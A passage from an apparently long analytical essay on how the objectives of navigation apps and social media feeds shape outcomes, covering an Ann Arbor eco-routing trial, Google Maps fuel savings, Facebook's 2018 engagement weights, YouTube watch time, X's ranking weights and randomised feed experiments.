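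The researchers recruited 43 drivers in May and June 2019, lent each one a phone with the app for two weeks and paid them $100. Before a trip, the driver answered a few questions, entered a destination and saw up to three routes: the one with the lowest fuel use, the fastest one and one that balanced the two. The app listed the distance, time and estimated fuel for each. The researchers told drivers to pick the route they found most desirable and said they didn't have to follow it.

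The drivers recorded 1,024 trips. According to slides by Bao (2020), in *Modeling Drivers’ Route Choices and Route Compliance*, 738 of them were valid, while the later paper uses 737, from 39 drivers. These are the averages per driver:

| Type of route | Share of choices | Followed all the way, if chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 83.4% | 61.1% |
| Lowest fuel use | 78.6% | 61.6% |
| Balanced | 70.7% | 59.9% |

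The shares in the first column add up to far more than 100% because the same route can be the fastest, the most economical and the balanced one. On 36% of the trips, the app offered only one route.

The 78.6% is therefore weak evidence of how willing drivers are to give up time to save fuel. Since 83.4% of the chosen routes were the fastest on offer, at most 16.6% can have been economical routes that were slower than an alternative. At least 62% must have been both the fastest and the most economical. Drivers also chose fast routes that weren't the most economical almost five percentage points more often than economical routes that weren't the fastest.

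Yu and colleagues compare their 78.6% with the study of Lund by Ericsson and colleagues, in which 54% of drivers' own routes were already the most economical. They credit the app with the difference. But the two studies covered different cities and found alternative routes in different ways, and the Ann Arbor trial had no group of drivers without the app. The drivers also knew they were testing a phone app called "Eco-Routing", which may have encouraged some of them to pick the green option.

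Drivers were more likely to choose the economical route on short trips. In the statistical model, each extra mile lowered the odds by about 5%. This is probably because the fastest route to a nearby shop is usually also the most economical, while on a longer trip the two routes can differ. Drivers also chose the economical route more often when the selected route burned more fuel per mile. Their age and sex made no clear difference.

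The order of the list also seems to have mattered. Drivers picked the first route on 76% of trips, the second on 20% and the third on 4%. When they picked the second, the odds that it was the economical one were about 85% lower than when they picked the first. Yu and colleagues conclude that an app can guide drivers to the economical route by listing it first. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the app usually listed the economical route first and drivers chose it for another reason, such as speed.

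On average, drivers followed their chosen route all the way on 56.7% of trips. The test was strict, since a single different turn on a public street counted as leaving the route, though detours within car parks and small housing developments did not. Multiplying the rates at which drivers chose and completed the economical route suggests that they did both on a little under half of all trips.

How often drivers kept to their chosen route hardly depended on its type, so they don't seem to have left the economical one because it saved fuel. Drivers with three or more household members in the car were more likely to stay on the route, but there were only about 14 such trips. The analysis leaves out traffic after departure, so some of the drivers who turned off may have been avoiding a jam.

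Habit is a better explanation. In *How Vehicle Connectivity Based Eco-Routing Choices Will Impact on Driver Decision-Making*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2022) had records of ordinary driving by some of the same people before and after the trial. They matched 63 trips with the app to 1,940 trips that the same 19 drivers made between the same places, at similar times and on similar days. They measured how far each path was from the one the app had recommended.

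Most drivers took much the same route before, during and after the trial. Drivers moved clearly closer to the recommended route only where their own route had varied a lot beforehand, and that change may have lasted. This exception rests on only about 16 trips, a quarter of the 63. Guo and colleagues suggest that apps should promote economical routes to people who have just moved house or are searching for a new destination.

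A planner's objective may make no difference to a driver with a fixed route to work. It has more influence on unfamiliar trips, but 56% of the trips in Ann Arbor were routine.

### Google's rule and its estimate of the savings

Google Maps requires less of its users than the Ann Arbor app did. When the setting for fuel-efficient routes is on, it recommends the most efficient route only if that route arrives at about the same time as the fastest one. If the extra time is significant or the saving too small, it shows the difference in fuel and lets the driver decide. When the setting is off, it recommends the fastest route without considering fuel, but still marks the most efficient alternative with a green leaf.

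The rule limits time and requires a minimum saving, but Google's help page doesn't give a number for either. By design, the rule excludes many of the largest savings, as the time limit did on the recorded trips in Ann Arbor.

To estimate the savings, Google first uses a model to predict the fuel use of every route the app offers. When a driver chooses a fuel-efficient route that isn't the fastest, Google subtracts that route's predicted fuel use from the fastest route's. It then adjusts the total for the mix of vehicles on the road, the emissions from producing the fuel, and mismatches between a car's engine type and the type the model assumed.

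By this method, fuel-efficient routing prevented about 2.7 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions in 2024, according to SDG News' *Google’s 2025 Environmental Report Reveals AI-Driven Climate Impact Amid Soaring Energy Demand*, which cites Google's annual report. Google's *Making AI helpful for everyone, including the planet* equates the saving to taking 630,000 petrol cars off the road for a year. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) gives a headline total of 41 million tonnes for 2025, but that covers nine products, including thermostats and solar tools.

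The total is large because there are so many trips. ESG News' *Google Maps Expands Sustainable Travel Features Across Europe* reports 500 million trips a month with the feature. At that rate, 2.7 million tonnes a year comes to about 450 grams per trip, roughly what burning 0.2 litres of petrol emits.

The figures for Brazil are much lower. According to Google's *Driving a Sustainable Future* (2025), 45 million people there took a fuel-efficient route in September 2025 and saved 2.1 million litres between them. Dividing one by the other gives

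2.1 million litres / 45 million users ≈ 0.047 litres per user

for the whole month. A car that uses 8 litres per 100 km would travel about 600 metres on that much fuel. At €1.80 a litre, it is worth about eight cents.

So an average user in Brazil saved about a quarter as much in a month as an average trip saved worldwide. Google doesn't explain the gap. Brazilians may have shorter trips or smaller cars, or the 45 million may include people whose most efficient route was also the fastest, in which case the method would count no saving. Outsiders can't tell why the figures differ until Google publishes the number of trips along with the litres.

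### What drivers would have done otherwise

Every estimate of a saving depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the change. Google assumes that each driver would have taken the fastest route. If a driver takes route A from the three-route example, which uses 3.0 litres, instead of the faster route C, which uses 3.2, Google would count a saving of 0.2 litres. The real saving depends on which route the driver would otherwise have taken.

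| Without the feature, the driver would have taken | Fuel on that route (litres) | Saving Google counts | Real saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route C, the fastest | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Route A, out of habit | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A long way round, out of habit | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The error can therefore be in either direction. Recorded trips in California suggest that the third kind of driver is common, since about half of the greener routes Zhu and colleagues found were also quicker than the ones drivers took. The habits of the Ann Arbor drivers suggest that the second kind exists too. In Salt Lake City, Arora and colleagues measured savings against the routes people actually drove, so their result can't be added to the savings from fuel-efficient routing or used to check them.

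Two other problems probably make Google's figure too high. Some drivers choose an economical route and then leave it, as the Ann Arbor drivers often did. If Google treats those trips as though the drivers had completed the route, it counts savings that may not have occurred. The optimizer's curse applies here too, because the same model picks the economical route and estimates what it saves.

The third problem is that Google compares two routes for one car and leaves out any delay that car causes to other traffic on the route it joins. This hardly matters where the economical route has spare capacity, but in the simulation of San Francisco by Shi and colleagues, eco-routing made trips noticeably slower. Comparing routes one trip at a time would miss such a slowdown, and could also miss the benefit to drivers who stay on a main road.

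Google reports a central estimate within a range of uncertainty and notes that no outside body has verified the Brazilian figures. The fastest route is still a sensible baseline for measuring how far the new objective changes the recommendation, because the app recommends the fastest route when the feature is off. How much less fuel a country burns as a result is a separate question. To help answer it, Google could run a switchback, turning the feature on and off for whole cities on alternate days, as it did with the surcharge, and comparing speeds and estimated fuel use on all their roads.

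### Through-traffic on residential streets

Even a perfect measurement of time and fuel would not capture how traffic affects people who live beside the road. A planner that minimises travel time will send drivers down a residential street to save them half a minute each, because its objective gives no weight to noise, danger to children or blocked driveways.

The best-known case is Leonia, New Jersey, a small borough beside the approach to the George Washington Bridge into Manhattan. *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities* cites it as a place where app-guided traffic kept residents from getting out of their driveways. In 2018 the borough closed dozens of streets to non-residents at rush hour, but a court later struck down the ban.

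Leonia doesn't seem to be unique. *Spatio-temporal Road Charge*, a University of California (UC ITS) policy brief, describes new or heavier congestion on local streets across the United States. It notes that a few companies now give directions to most of the population, and that tens of thousands of ride-hailing drivers in a single city may all use the same app. City Monitor quotes a resident who gave up cycling on her road in about 2013 because "the traffic levels exploded". She estimates that a quarter of the vehicles there are cabs, all with satnavs.

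These accounts show that residents suffer from the traffic, but they are weak evidence of how much of it comes from apps. The number of ride-hailing cars grew over the same years, and drivers knew about shortcuts before they had the apps. To separate the causes, someone would have to count cars on residential streets with and without the apps' advice.

The simulations by Cornacchia and colleagues, in which navigation services concentrated traffic on main roads, don't necessarily contradict the claim that apps push cars onto side streets, because the simulations left out live traffic information. Cabannes (2022), in *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, concludes that real-time routing has spread congestion through the road network. The same app could plausibly fill the main roads in mid-morning and the side streets during the evening rush hour.

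Navigation companies see spreading traffic as a benefit. When Google added traffic information to its maps in 2007, it said, "We can't make traffic go away", and presented the feature as a help to drivers. Arora and Kreidieh go further and argue that coordinated routing helps all road users, citing the outer roads around Atlanta that carried more cars and still flowed well. This addresses complaints about jams but not the concerns of people who live on those roads, because a street can flow freely and still be louder and harder to cross with more cars on it.

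Routing for the system optimum wouldn't necessarily protect residents either, because it counts the delay to all drivers but not the effects on people at home. It could even send more cars past their homes, since using the spare capacity on quiet streets reduces total travel time. When Google moved traffic in the ten-city experiment, it tried to use roads of the same type, which presumably kept many cars off small streets. Arora and Kreidieh report no measurements of noise, crashes or traffic on residential streets.

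A designer could use the same kind of surcharge in the other direction. Suppose a shortcut past a row of houses saves one minute. If the planner adds two minutes to its travel time estimate for that street, through-drivers stay on the main road. People who live there get the same directions as before, because every route to their door includes the surcharge. Drivers on the main road lose a little time to the extra cars, so somebody has to decide how many minutes of driving a quieter street is worth.

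The University of California brief proposes a real charge that varies by place and time. It would also apply to drivers who use another app or none. If the charge were €0.80, a driver who values an hour at €24 would give up the one-minute shortcut, because €0.80 is worth two minutes to them. A driver who values an hour at €60 would pay and take the shortcut, since the charge is worth only 48 seconds to them. Closing the street keeps both drivers out, which may be why Leonia chose closures.

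## What company records show about changed feed objectives

Most of what outsiders know about changes to feed objectives comes from company announcements, leaked documents and published code. This is because residents can see when an app sends more cars down their street, but Facebook users see only their own feed and can't tell how it would look with different weights.

### Why Facebook changed its feed in 2018

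In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". Mosseri (2018), the head of the feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts users might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher up. His examples were a friend asking for advice or travel tips, and a news article or video that prompted a lot of discussion. The feed would give more space to posts from friends and family and less to those from publishers and businesses.

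Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change was meant to improve users' well-being. A month earlier, in *Hard Questions*, company researchers Ginsberg and Burke (2017) had set out the evidence, distinguishing passive scrolling from interacting with people. In one experiment, students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends on it. In a study that Facebook ran with Carnegie Mellon University, people who sent or received more messages, comments and Timeline posts reported improvements in loneliness and depression, especially if they were in touch with close friends.

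This research supports only part of the new objective. It is mostly about direct contact between people who know each other, and it gives little reason to think that a long comment under a newspaper's post benefits anyone.

Facebook also had a business reason to change its feed's objective. Drawing on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that people were writing fewer posts of their own. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. A data scientist later wrote that the teams never worked out why the numbers had fallen, though they suspected that professional videos were crowding out posts by friends.

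### Thirty points for a long comment

Facebook put the new goal into practice by assigning points to each kind of interaction. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz describes for CNN how staff chose the numbers in little more than a month. They asked over 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also predicted how many more posts people would write after each kind of feedback, using experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual.

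These were the points for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Hagey and Horwitz give the same values for likes, reactions, reshares and long comments, but they list an RSVP at 30 points. Merrill and Oremus (2021) also report, in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, that a reply could count up to 30 times as much as a like. All three reports draw on documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, so their agreement confirms that reporters read the documents correctly but is not independent evidence. Facebook doesn't dispute the figure in any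 of the replies quoted in these reports.

Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A long comment between strangers was therefore worth 9 points, as much as nine likes between friends if friends' likes counted in full.

In the surveys, people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, but the points gave more weight to the type. The type of interaction could change the score by a factor of 30, while the difference between a stranger and a friend changed it by a factor of just over three. One reason may be that the experiments with extra likes and comments measured how much feedback encouraged people to post again, not how meaningful they found it.

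The multiplier can still determine which post comes first. In the invented feed, a weight of 30 put the political dispute above the holiday photo, with scores of 0.65 and 0.26. If a stranger had posted the dispute and a friend had posted the photo, the dispute's score would fall to 0.195 and the photo would rank first.

*Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* (Stray, 2020) quotes Zuckerberg telling investors that Facebook would use a survey panel of thousands to count the interactions that people themselves reported as meaningful. The points instead count every long comment between the same two people as equally meaningful. Stray's main criticism is that Facebook never published an evaluation of whether the change improved anyone's well-being.

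### A conversation or a quarrel

A long comment takes some effort, so it is good evidence that a post mattered to the commenter, but it doesn't show whether they were glad to have seen it. "Congratulations, I'm so happy for you both" and "You have no idea what you're talking about" both have more than five different words, so both would have earned 30 points. "Congratulations!" was too short to count as significant.

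Quarrels can also go on longer than friendly exchanges, because people may answer congratulations with a like but an insult with a long reply. Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings of data, gives the example of a user who leaves an angry comment on an uncle's clickbait video and gets an insult in reply. Both comments raise the score, and the feed learns to show the user more of the same. The lower weight given to interactions between strangers doesn't prevent this, because the two are relatives.

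Edwin Chen, the company's founder, used to work at Facebook. He says data scientists there regularly found that the experiments that most increased meaningful social interactions also did the most to spread low-quality content. He gives no figures, and he has a commercial interest in the alternative he recommends, paying people to rate posts.

A Facebook researcher looked for the same problem in November 2018. Metz reports that posts linking to BuzzFeed, an online publisher, got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the researcher found a similar problem at other popular publishers. A shocking headline could attract both clicks and negative comments, so this doesn't prove that the comments caused the clicks.

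Emoji reactions are ambiguous too. In Myanmar, people see a "haha" on a serious post as an insult. Merrill and Oremus report that Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to click "angry" to show dislike, although the click would make Facebook show similar posts more often.

### What publishers and political parties reported

In autumn 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive content. One of his examples was a BuzzFeed list of things white people are "guilty of saying", which received 16,000 comments, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's news videos and articles about animals struggled. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

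Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. In an internal report from April 2019, the researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had led it to go from 50% negative posts to 80%. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

These accounts fit the model by Milli and colleagues, in which producers put more effort into whatever the weights reward. But the people giving the accounts were not neutral. BuzzFeed was losing traffic, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm rather than its own strategists for its insults. A researcher could check the Polish estimate by counting the party's posts, but the documents don't name the party.

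The public figures are harder to interpret. According to the measurement company Comscore, BuzzFeed's traffic was 13% lower in the first half of 2018 than in the six months before. ABC News lost 12%, the right-wing site Breitbart 46% and the local news forum Topix 53%. Facebook had warned publishers that they would lose reach, so the change probably explains some of these losses. But Facebook exempted no comparable group of publishers from it, so nobody can say how much traffic these sites would have lost anyway.

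Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. The conflict alone could explain the increase, and the period began before Facebook changed its ranking. According to a 2019 report described by Nieman Lab (2021), articles on abortion, religion and guns did better after the change, and many pages drew mostly angry reactions. That comparison also lacks a group of users who kept the old feed.

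Other changes overlapped with this one. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that his political videos began to do worse in mid-2017, half a year before the announcement.

Facebook could run A/B tests, which allowed better comparisons than outsiders could make. In August 2018 tests, the new ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found content from close connections more meaningful and trustworthy than content from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feed had got worse.

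The reports disagree about how the change affected time spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz write that it fell, as Facebook had predicted. Metz, citing an internal note from 2019, writes that the change increased the time people spent looking at their feeds. Both could be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook, such as videos opened from the feed.

The effects also varied by country. In April 2018 Facebook found that the new objective was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By September it had identified 11 countries where it gave video more weight. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that maximising meaningful social interactions no longer increased visits, so even an effect measured correctly in a controlled test might not last.

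### Reshares and comments further down the chain

Facebook's new formula scored a post on what the viewer was likely to do and on how much the viewer's friends were likely to comment on it or share it again if the viewer reshared it. Staff called this predicted later activity "downstream MSI", where MSI stands for "meaningful social interactions".

An example with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of resharing a political post, and each reshare leads to an average of ten long comments by other people. At 30 points each, those comments are worth 300 points, so the predicted later activity adds

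0.01 × 300 = 3 points

to the post's score. A friend's photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a long comment scores 0.8 points. The political post ranks above it even though the user will almost certainly ignore it. Without the downstream part, the political post scores only 0.05 points, for the chance of the reshare itself.

Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In early tests, reducing the downstream part for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

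Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other kinds of posts. She wrote in April 2020 that Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but would not launch it if it caused a material loss in meaningful social interactions. Facebook was therefore judging a correction to its objective partly by the score on that objective.

Limiting the change to civic and health posts created another difficulty, because a model first had to identify them. In an undated internal post, a Facebook employee said the model missed too many civic posts in countries at risk of violence, and so proposed removing the downstream part for all content there. Hagey and Horwitz mention that Facebook was already making such changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

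In August 2021 Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

### The weight of an angry reaction

Facebook introduced the five emoji reactions in 2016 and began to count each as five likes in 2017. Its reasoning was that choosing an emoji takes an extra step, so the post must have made a stronger impression. Merrill and Oremus trace how the weights changed, in points relative to a like:

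| Period | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| After the 2018 cut | 4 | 4 |
| After the first 2020 cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From autumn 2020 | 0 | 2 |

In 2019, Facebook data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on political misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content. That July, employees proposed giving some reactions less weight than others, but Facebook dropped the idea at the last minute. One employee later wrote that the company had chosen caution because it did not want to distinguish between emotions. Some staff argued that anger can be legitimate, for example in protests against corrupt governments.

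When Facebook finally reduced the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. This is some of the clearest evidence in the leaked documents that a weight affects what people see. However, at about the same time, Facebook raised the weights of "love" and "sad" and stopped counting single-character comments, such as a full stop, which had been worth 15 likes each. Those changes may have contributed to the results.

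Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises the Washington Post's emphasis on anger, because Facebook had given all five emoji the same extra weight. Click counts from 2020 support this criticism. Users clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, so at equal weights love added about 26 times as many points. Angry clicks were concentrated on a small share of posts, so they could still have a large effect on those posts.

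Reducing the scores of bad posts didn't always work either. The average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Halving such a score would still leave it at 500 million, far above average. A rule that kept the post out of the feed would have worked at any score.

Facebook also let the weight on live video go as high as 600 to encourage people to use it. According to an internal document, this caused several low-quality videos to spread extremely fast. The company capped the weight at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

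### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

Facebook also tried adding a new prediction to the objective instead of adjusting the old weights. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) describe the experiments in the New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*. The company asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. It then trained a model to predict these ratings and moved posts down the feed when their predicted rating was bad.

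In the first test, users saw less of the objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. In a second test, the team moved more posts down, each by a smaller amount. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds than in the first test, but visits and time spent did not fall. Facebook approved the second version.

A summary of the first test gives the fall in visits as the reason for trying something else, so the company may have put visits before the good of the world. But the fall may also mean that some users were getting less from the feed. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people may scroll for too long on impulse, but they open the app only if they expect to benefit, so fewer visits are a stronger sign of a worse feed than fewer minutes. If real users behave that way, the first version made the feed worse for some of them. If they open Facebook mainly out of habit,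 fewer visits may have done them no harm. Roose and colleagues don't report how large the fall was or whether it lasted.

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. He also said the newspaper's sources had no power to make the decisions.

To deal directly with quarrels, employees also built a model to find "hate bait", posts that break no rules but attract many hateful comments. Facebook used it for groups but not for pages. Two people with knowledge of the discussions said the policy team had found that using it on pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive responsible, denied that politics was the reason. He said using the model on pages could punish publishers for what their followers wrote, and that opponents could reduce a page's reach by filling it with toxic comments.

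After the US election of November 2020, Facebook temporarily gave more weight to its quality scores for news publishers. Employees said that CNN, NPR and the New York Times became much more visible, and that strongly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible. Some staff wanted to keep this "nicer news feed", but Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, said the company had always meant the change to be temporary.

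### Facebook's reply and the limits of the leaks

In October 2021 Zuckerberg defended the 2018 change in a note to staff, which GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More* reproduces. He wrote that Facebook had shown fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family, even though it knew people would spend less time on the site. He asked whether a company that put profit before people would do that.

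Zuckerberg's explanation has some support. Stray cites Facebook's estimate that related changes to video cut time on the site by about 5% at the end of 2017, or 50 million hours a day. But the documents show that the company was also worried about losing comments and users, and the new objective helped with both. Zuckerberg's explanation and this business motive can both be true.

Zuckerberg also argued that polarisation has increased in the United States but not in many other countries where people use social media just as much. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that social media alone divides societies, but it doesn't address the Polish party's narrower complaint about what it had to post to be seen.

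Replying for the company in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) said the newspaper had quoted selectively from leaked material. He added that some of the fixes researchers propose have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, so rejecting one doesn't mean ignoring the research. Vanian (2021), in *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg strikes back at media coverage and Apple*, reported that Zuckerberg told investors the coverage was a coordinated effort to paint a false picture.

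A former employee who had worked on these problems told Newton, in *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, that most of the "papers" are posts and comment threads from the company's internal social network, and that reporters should explain this. An employee's post is good evidence of a weight or a test result that its author had direct access to, but weaker evidence of what the company as a whole believed.

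The collection also has gaps. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin on the news site Gizmodo, includes 37 of the documents. Among them are parts two, four and five of a series explaining meaningful social interactions, but Gizmodo withheld parts one and three because they contain sensitive information.

"Is Ranking Good?", a 2018 presentation among the published documents, argues that people use Facebook less as soon as it turns ranking off, but that ranking also makes friendships less meaningful. If the feed hides posts from people you don't care about, adding them as friends has no downside. Some of the author's colleagues disagreed in the comments, so a newspaper could quote the document out of context to support either view.

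### From clicks to watch time on YouTube

YouTube once chose its suggestions mainly to get people to click. In October 2012 it told its video makers that it had begun to favour videos that kept people watching, first in suggested videos in March and later in search. Earlier that year, it had said that the old system rewarded misleading or suggestive preview images, and that viewers often clicked on videos with such images and then abandoned them.

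The new objective counted both the time someone spent watching a video and the time they spent on videos afterwards. A two-minute video that led to half an hour of further viewing could therefore score higher than a ten-minute video after which people closed the app. YouTube warned video makers that shortening or lengthening their videos would not necessarily help.

According to a later account by YouTube, views fell by 20% immediately, and total viewing time rose. The average view must therefore have become at least 25% longer. A company that still judged itself by clicks would have seen the drop in views as a serious failure.

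YouTube also took the extra viewing time as a sign that people were happier. Viewing time was a better sign of this than clicks, because someone who clicks on a video billed as a Wimbledon match and finds a man talking in his bedroom will soon leave. But people can also keep watching without getting much out of it, as the example of moreish feeds showed. Chen, who had also worked at YouTube, recalls in *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?* that optimising for watch time produced longer videos for no good reason, and that people still clicked on racy preview images.

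*YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that critics inside and outside the company blamed watch time for rewarding outlandish and offensive videos. YouTube also uses such metrics to decide how to pay its staff and run its business, so a poor metric can influence people's decisions even where no algorithm is involved. Stray writes that from 2012 to 2016 the company was working towards a target of a billion hours of viewing a day.

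### Adding viewers' ratings

YouTube says it changed its recommendations in 2016 to focus on satisfaction. It now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Because few people answer, it trains a model on their answers to predict everyone else's, and tests its predictions on answers left out of the training.

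Suppose a viewer would watch one video for 20 minutes and another for 10. The chance of a high rating is 30% for the first and 80% for the second. These figures are invented, and YouTube's actual formula is more complicated, but multiplying time by that chance gives

20 × 0.3 = 6 valued minutes

for the first video and 8 for the second. Ranking by watch time would put the first video on top, and ranking by valued watch time the second.

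Ratings also have weaknesses. Fans tend to rate their favourite stars highly whatever they post. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford University, told Bergen and Shaw that recent videos on a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Viewers can also organise against a video. In December 2018, huge numbers of them clicked "dislike" on YouTube's own review of the year to protest against its policies. Surge AI says that only certain kinds of people answer surveys. Chen says he has often seen satisfaction scores rise after his team made a recommender worse on purpose.

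YouTube doesn't rely on satisfaction alone, because people may be very satisfied with a video it doesn't want to recommend, such as one claiming that the Earth is flat. It pays people to judge whether such videos are misleading or harmful, trains a model on their judgements and moves the worst ones down. After it began doing this in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they didn't subscribe to. The figure depends on YouTube's own definition of a bad video, and it mainly shows that the company can reduce viewing of the videos it targets.

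Promoting better content doesn't always reduce viewing time. When YouTube demoted sensational tabloid videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on them. Stray cites a similar case from John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*, in which action against clickbait reduced viewing at first, but it recovered within a few months as people looked for more satisfying videos. A short test would have recorded only the drop, which is also a reason to be careful with the first "bad for the world" result.

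According to its help pages, YouTube now has two goals for its recommendations: to help viewers find videos they want to watch, and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. YouTube doesn't say on those pages how it weighs the two goals when they conflict.

### A like and a reply on Twitter and X

In 2023 Twitter, now called X, published part of its ranking code. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, an analysis from CSMaP at New York University, reports that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found the ranking weights in an accompanying text file. A like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the post's author answered 75 times as much.

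The company later revised these weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new ones as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 12 for a click on the author's profile that led to further activity, and 13.5 for a reply.

X withheld the weights from its January 2026 release "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. X published an update in May, and Roberg's *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* describes an attempt to run it. The code included the names of more than 60 settings, including the weights for likes and reports, but the file with their values was missing. X added the values in August.

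| Release | Weight of a like | Weight of a reply | Likes per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first version | 0.5 | 27 | 54 |
| 2023, revised | 0.5 | 13.5 | 27 |
| January and May 2026 | Not published | Not published | – |
| August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |

Replies seem to have become much less important relative to likes. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. The like adds 0.025 to the post's score under all three sets of weights. The reply adds 0.054 under the first set, 0.027 under the second and 0.010 under the third, so it goes from counting about twice as much as the like to counting less than half as much.

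This assumes that the predictions stayed the same, which is unlikely over three years. The 2026 formula also covers many more actions, some of which may raise the same posts that replies used to. So the weights alone can't show whether X now displays fewer arguments. Chen recalls that optimising for likes and replies at Twitter brought toxic posts to the top of the feed, but he gives no measurements to compare with today's feed.

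Besides the weights, the August release includes the system that filters problematic content, Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* for the German site ComputerBase. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, lists what X published and left out. X disclosed the order of the filters, the number of posts each source can supply and the design of its prediction model, Phoenix. It left out the trained version of Phoenix that runs on the site, the auction that places advertisements, the way it compiles each user's history and several of the cut-off values for its filters.

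Without the trained model, outsiders can't calculate the chance that a real user will like or reply to a post, so they can't re-rank that user's feed with different weights to see which posts would move. Commenting on the 2023 release, the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that data matters much more than code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

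## Randomised experiments on social media feeds

Outsiders without X's or Facebook's trained models can still A/B test a new ranking on real users. If the randomly assigned groups are large enough, they start out alike on average, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of the feed.

Changing the ranking usually has a large effect on what people see, a smaller one on what they do on the platform, and a small or undetectable one on their political attitudes. The attitude researchers measure most often is affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. They often use a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

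Researchers report many other results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people or posts typically differ. On a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 SD moves someone from the middle to above 54% of the group, and a shift of 0.5 SD moves them above 69%.

### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023, 806 American users let a browser extension collect the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown them, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about all these tweets, mixed together in random order.

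The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from time order.

| Measure | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political opponent's side | +0.24 |
| Anger that readers felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness that readers felt | +0.12 |
| Readers' view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Readers' view of their own side | +0.08 |
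| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

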